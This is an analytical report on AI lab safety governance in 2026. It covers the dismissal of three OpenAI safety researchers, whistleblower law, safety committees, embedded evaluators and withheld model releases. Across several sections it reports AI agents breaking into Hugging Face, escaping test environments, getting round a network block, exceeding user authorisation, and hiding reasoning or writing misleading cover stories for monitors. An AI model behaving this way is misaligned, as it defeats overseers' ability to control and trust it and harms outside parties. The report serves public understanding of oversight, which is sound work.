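Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI on safety and on making models follow human intentions. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on the chain of thought, the written working that a reasoning model produces before it answers. The paper argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read this working and see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

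A company can lose its view of a model's reasoning by designing the model to reason more internally and write less down. Alexander's looped transformer is one such design. Competitors would have to give up these designs together, so brokers are well suited to work on the problem.

In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. According to the Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed. Greenblatt's demand had nearly reached a decision, and Balesni had taken care to involve people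 with authority at each step.

Korbak's contact with outsiders was part of his job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical point of contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

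Wang's activism was mostly about the speed of development. She signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, credits her with coining "pacing" in this sense, citing the three researchers' own letter.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for The Information's source.

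OpenAI's security team called several employees into meetings, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for their Signal chats with him. The team found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October.

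By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says it told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says it told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for work and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and told nobody else what it contained.

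OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 9 October, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces it. Its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went further than their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that the app wasn't the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

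Both sides agree that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, that he used Signal as well as the approved system, and that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They disagree on whether the three shared anything confidential and on why the company fired them. All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being that article's source, and it has not said what information they mishandled.

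#### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI's account is plausible. Somebody had apparently talked to a reporter about one of its most valuable designs, and two of the three had been in private contact with the person its investigators suspected. Disappearing messages would also have looked bad to an investigator, because they destroy evidence of whether someone had leaked. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, especially details that would reveal the secret it was trying to protect.

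The researchers can reply that a company protecting secrets could still tell the employee privately, in writing, what she did. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to do that. Korbak says disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and the arrest of the engineer suggests that staff had good reason to worry about eavesdroppers. If OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox, it has never publicly explained what she did wrong.

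The choice of people suggests a motive but doesn't prove it. Korbak had argued for giving METR more access, while Balesni had campaigned internally for readable reasoning and Wang for a slower pace. A manager who wanted to quiet the safety staff might well have picked these three. But they also had the most outside contacts, so an honest leak investigation would have reached them early. Mowshowitz thinks most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but he admits that the public facts fit anything from a pretext to a serious offence.

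### The researchers' letter and the effect on colleagues

The researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

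They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers continue to talk openly with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This last request is the most useful to other staff, because an employee who knows she may discuss a topic with a named person on one approved system can stay within the rules, instead of learning where the limit is when security calls her in.

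OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end outside evaluation, but by late October it had at least announced a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers.

Colleagues may still have become more careful. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey or a count of concerns raised before and after the firings. Staff silence isn't evidence that they feel safe, since frightened people would be silent too. If Wang is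 right, an embedded evaluator could work inside OpenAI with access to its systems and still miss what staff tell each other only in private.

Outside campaigners took up the case on the day of the dismissals, when Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted one who accused Altman of calling for a slowdown while firing the people hired to keep the public safe. The researchers' outside allies in the disputed contacts were an evaluator and an independent researcher, not campaigners. An insider who worked with campaigners would presumably get less benefit of the doubt.

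*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also repeated a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. If that is accurate, staff who raised their concerns only inside the company had little success either.

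Casar and his colleagues couldn't force an answer because they were in the minority. That may soon change, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate AI companies, though the party hadn't settled its approach to AI policy. The three researchers had announced no lawsuit by the end of November. A lawsuit could be the most likely way for the public to learn what OpenAI's investigators found, because a court can order a company to hand over its evidence.

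### What whistleblower law covers

In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for no reason or for any reason that isn't illegal. A dismissed researcher therefore has to show that she did something the law specifically protects and that this contributed to her dismissal. The table compares the main laws and the leading federal proposal.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
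|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Lab employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues able to investigate |
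| EU Whistleblower Directive (covering the AI Act since August 2026) | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress, managers, or colleagues able to investigate |

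SB 53 addresses one of the Right to Warn signatories' main complaints by covering some dangers that aren't illegal. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The law sets a high bar, though. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer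 who runs the computers and happens to discover a danger may not qualify, because assessing it isn't her job.

The EU rules come closest to the Right to Warn principle on going public. A person who has reported a breach to the authorities can publish it if they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go straight to the public if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent. The rules also protect her if she reveals trade secrets, provided she had reasonable grounds to think she needed to. But they cover only breaches of EU law, and they are of little use to a researcher in San Francisco. They don't apply in London either, where many of DeepMind's staff work. Britain's 1998 law protects reports of likely danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule, but it sets much stricter conditions for reports that go beyond the employer or an official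 regulator.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again. The other federal bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) deal mainly with audits, shutdown mechanisms and bans. One of them, the Frontier Act, would let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, which might eventually give staff more outsiders they could safely talk to.

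A 2016 federal law also lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A researcher who isn't sure whether she has found a violation can therefore ask her own lawyer first.

### Three acts and whether the law protects them

The examples below assume a researcher on a safety team at a lab in California.

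#### Sharing a secret-free proposal

If a lab researcher writes a proposal that all labs keep their models' reasoning readable, removes everything confidential, and sends it to an independent researcher, she has probably broken no law. Because the document contains no trade secrets, the company would have little to sue her for unless her contract covers more than secrets.

She has very little protection against dismissal, however, because whistleblower law doesn't cover reports to independent researchers. Her best legal argument would probably concern what she did inside the company. SB 53 might help her if she had told executives that unreadable models posed a catastrophic danger and could show that this contributed to her dismissal. Federal labour law protects some collective action by employees, but only if it is closely enough connected with their working conditions.

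A lab researcher and her company may also disagree about what counts as confidential. Balesni says he removed the secrets, and Aschenbrenner thought his document was harmless. Written permission for the exact text would help a great deal, but asking for it lets the company refuse.

#### Confirming a rumour to a campaigner

Suppose a campaigner has read a press report that the lab's next model hides its reasoning, and asks the researcher whether it is true. If she says yes, she has disclosed something, even though the rumour is already public. Rivals can now be sure the rumour is true, and they may decide to build the same thing.

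None of the laws in the table protects her in the United States, and the company could sue her as well as fire her. Even in the EU, she would normally be protected only if she was reporting a breach of the law and had gone to the authorities first. Refusing to answer is safe only if she does it every time. If she denies false rumours and declines to comment on true ones, a campaigner will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true.

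The researcher can still say what she thinks about unreadable models in general, and point the campaigner to published research. Pachocki could comment publicly on The Information's story about Astra because he was speaking as the company's chief scientist. The researcher can't comment on such stories, even to correct an error.

#### Reporting a hazard to a regulator

Suppose instead that the lab's agents keep escaping from their test environment, managers won't fix the problem, and she tells the California attorney general. Her report is the best protected of the three acts. SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as a danger, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk is large enough. If the agents have broken into other people's computers, the state's general whistleblower law may also cover her, whatever her job, because unauthorised access can be a crime.

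She would have a weaker case if she reported a design that only makes the model harder to read. No law forbids that design, and she might struggle to connect it with a specific danger on the scale SB 53 requires. But SB 53 also makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had promised in its framework to monitor its models' reasoning and then stopped, she could report that as a breach.

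California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could probably use the information. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The complaint also quotes a public warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. These employees helped the state's case by publishing their opinion, without giving the state any secrets.

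## What safety structures in AI labs can decide

A safety researcher who thinks a model is dangerous will usually tell a manager or a committee long before she considers writing to the attorney general. What happens next depends on whether the committee can hold back a release or stop a training run, or can only advise the executive who wants the launch.

### Who can stop a release or a training run

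Most of the rules are in three published policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The table follows these versions. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

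| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews safety | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff | Responsible Scaling Officer, drawing on the safety teams | Responsibility and Safety Council, AGI Safety Council or a Google-wide council |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he names | The chief executive and the officer together | The council that reviews the case for release |
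| Power over training | Safeguards during development once a model reaches the "critical" level | A pledge to pause, until February 2026 | No explicit power to stop a run |
| Who can overrule | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board | Not stated |
| How staff raise a matter | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline | Anonymous report to the officer, or to directors if it concerns him | None set out in the framework |

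OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Sam Altman, or whoever he chooses, makes the decision and can accept a risk that the group advised against. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power, and OpenAI can't easily take it away. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, the company agreed in writing that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's framework would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition that follows the restructuring, considers another concession more important: directors must weigh only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, in safety and security decisions. If OpenAI broke these promises, it would have to answer to both state governments.

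A committee also has to know what the company is doing. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Daniel Kokotajlo later told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board reviewed it. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it.

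At Anthropic, the officer shares the decision with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and so has more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group. But Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he has much the same interests as Amodei. The anonymous channel covers breaches of the policy, not concerns that the policy itself is too weak.

Google DeepMind has published the least about who can overrule whom. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board, but Google never announced who sat on the board. This history helps explain why DeepMind's union organisers want an independent body.

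All these powers mainly concern releases, but releases now account for only part of the danger. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before a company releases them, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used a model the company had no plans to release. A committee that can only block releases would have had no decision to make about Model 2.

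OpenAI has begun to move its safety checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case, already used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is an organised argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November safety statement. This gives OpenAI a real power to stop work, but it helps a worried employee only if she can reach someone authorised to give the order.

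### How evaluators asked to come inside

The demand that labs give outside evaluators staff-level access went through all five steps of the route in 2026. Outsiders had already been assessing models for years, mostly on the labs' terms. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, Anthropic provided the unredacted report, interviews with key employees and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

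OpenAI kept tighter control. When METR evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top. METR had also run a pilot risk assessment with several companies that spring. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that it had been slow to challenge redactions and that a company could leave the process at any time without anyone knowing.

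The calls for more access came partly from former insiders. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper had 47 co-authors, defined four levels of assurance and argued that credible audits depend on deep access. In April, Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

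The Hugging Face attack gave evaluators a much stronger case for working inside the labs. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated it, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

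### From the September pledge to two sets of contracts

On 12 September Amodei listed three steps for slowing AI development safely: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it promised to do so. Altman promised to match it and spoke of "employee-like access". Their staff then had to agree on what this public commitment meant.

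Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators post permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the labs, because a bank inspector works for the state and has legal powers, and the bank can't choose a different one.

In difficult negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Evaluators replied that judging a model's risks may require the same information. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement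 with METR that covers most of these requests.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, are research labs that study how models behave. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
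| Access | Systems roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; OpenAI can withhold material for security, trade secrets or technical reasons | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
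| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two public reports | No results on models that stay internal |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Not specified in OpenAI's summary |

METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed more than this. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

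#### The criticism of OpenAI's terms

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

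Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An insider would probably care most about this last gap.

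Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and wants to tell the Apollo researchers down the corridor. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, the researchers have to inform the company before they can discuss it properly with her. If they do talk, Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This gives OpenAI some reason to be honest, but it doesn't protect the engineer, and OpenAI now knows she spoke to Apollo.

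OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs its outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are fair points about a pilot. Limited access can still be useful. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

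Only METR has staff-level access at Anthropic, and Anthropic still keeps its model architectures from METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, a stricter rule than Apollo accepted at OpenAI. Even so, ordinary Anthropic employees may talk freely about most things to at least one evaluator. OpenAI had promised the same but has no such evaluator.

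### Who moved the companies

The White House Accord, in which six technology companies promised independent assessments of their safety controls, can't have caused the September pledge because it came 17 days later. California's lawsuit didn't prompt OpenAI's agreements either. Bonta sued on 16 November, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. However, the state had already been sending subpoenas.

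The accord may have affected the terms, however. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. A promise of independent assessment is much easier to keep than one of employee-like access, so the government may have given OpenAI a lower standard to meet, probably unintentionally.

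The Hugging Face attack and the incidents after it were probably the main reason executives accepted inspection at all. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in thinking inside the labs (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). But the incidents didn't settle what companies should do next. METR had published an outline of what outside investigators would need on 28 July, and had spent a year doing reviews at Anthropic. Its proposals supplied the details of a vague promise, as the French LGBT activists' training courses had.

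The role of insiders is harder to judge. The July staff letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation four days before Amodei's essay made it awkward for executives to do nothing, but neither included a request for embedded evaluators. Tomek Korbak had argued inside OpenAI for giving METR more access to the Hugging Face records. There is no public evidence that either company's safety committee proposed embedded evaluators. Insiders may still make their largest contribution, since METR's access at Anthropic will be much more useful if staff use their permission to talk.

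The successful campaigners were professional evaluators who wanted to do the work themselves. Protesters had mostly asked for a pause, but the result on this point was inspectors. The evaluators also have their own interests. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for these assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire reportedly turned down an OpenAI offer of more than $5 billion.

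### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. As with the evaluators, the company adopted an outside group's design. METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea of such policies, and it published its own case for them a week later.

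In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its rivals went ahead. The company also argued that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against a determined foreign state. It instead promised public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, some of them open to outside review.

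These reasons are serious, and much of the July staff letter rests on the same argument about acting alone. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A company gives up very little by pledging to pause when it is far ahead, so the new version removes the promise where it would matter most. Anthropic's best answer is that in 2023 it expected other companies and governments to follow, and they mostly didn't.

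The withdrawal also shows that insiders can't rely on a written commitment if the company can change it. Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy and the board approved them. An employee who objected had no breach to report, because the company was following the proper procedure for changing the rule. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are harder to change because executives can't amend them at a board meeting.

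It is less clear whether dropping the pledge changed what Anthropic did. The company never announced a pause under it. Later in 2026, after dropping the pledge, it delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic told Axios in August that its commitment to scaling safely hadn't changed. It has also let METR examine its risk reports, and reviews came out in May, October and November. METR can now tell the public if Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its models, but no rule requires Anthropic to stop if they do.

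### Holding models back without a campaign

Several times in 2026 a lab limited or cancelled a release without any campaigner asking it to. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only a little over 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. This was three months before the Hugging Face attack, so fear of another public scandal explains the decision less well than it explains later ones. Anthropic had other reasons to favour the decision, since holding back a model as too dangerous is good publicity and the chosen partners were valuable customers.

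In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The written rule seems to have mattered, because the framework defined in advance which capability should worry the company. The delay was short, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out the model to selected customers on 3 September.

The government also took part in some of these decisions. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners, which The Information described as a new normal after the Trump administration's confrontation with Anthropic. A staged release that looks like caution can therefore be partly a response to officials.

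#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best example in favour of internal judgement is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. Campaigners wanted slower development in general, but this decision followed a particular test result that they could not have known about.

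But on 20 September, shortly before the decision, a model in training had got round a network block and reached the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Legislators and state officials were already investigating the summer's attack. A model that ignores its limits is also a poor product, so a company would have commercial reasons to hold it back even if nobody on its staff cared about catastrophe. Internal testing very probably influenced the decision, but the summer's pressure may have determined how bad a result had to be before executives acted on it. It isn't known whether the Safety Advisory Group pressed for the decision or Altman made up his own mind, which limits what the decision can show about OpenAI's structures.

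#### Staff who think some models should never come out

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in some tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

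The report has too many sources to dismiss easily as the complaint of a few unhappy people. But it does not show how many employees agree, since the sources were anonymous and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is an important objection to a solution some staff wanted. They proposed reserving the most powerful models for use inside the companies and giving outsiders only products built on them. That would stop criminals from using the models directly. It would also leave a few companies with far more capable systems than anyone else, and those systems would still be working among the company's own code and computers, where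 an escape could do the most damage. A campaigner who persuaded a lab not to release a model might also make it harder for outsiders to examine.

Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits before safety. In the cases where internal judgement visibly changed a decision, executives had agreed with the testers, and the launch was postponed or narrowed. The employees who want to stop training are asking for much more, and neither company has announced a decision that goes that far. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who had already written to Altman about the October dismissals, as saying that Americans deserve to hear from these employees directly. Most of them are anonymous and would have to identify themselves to testify.
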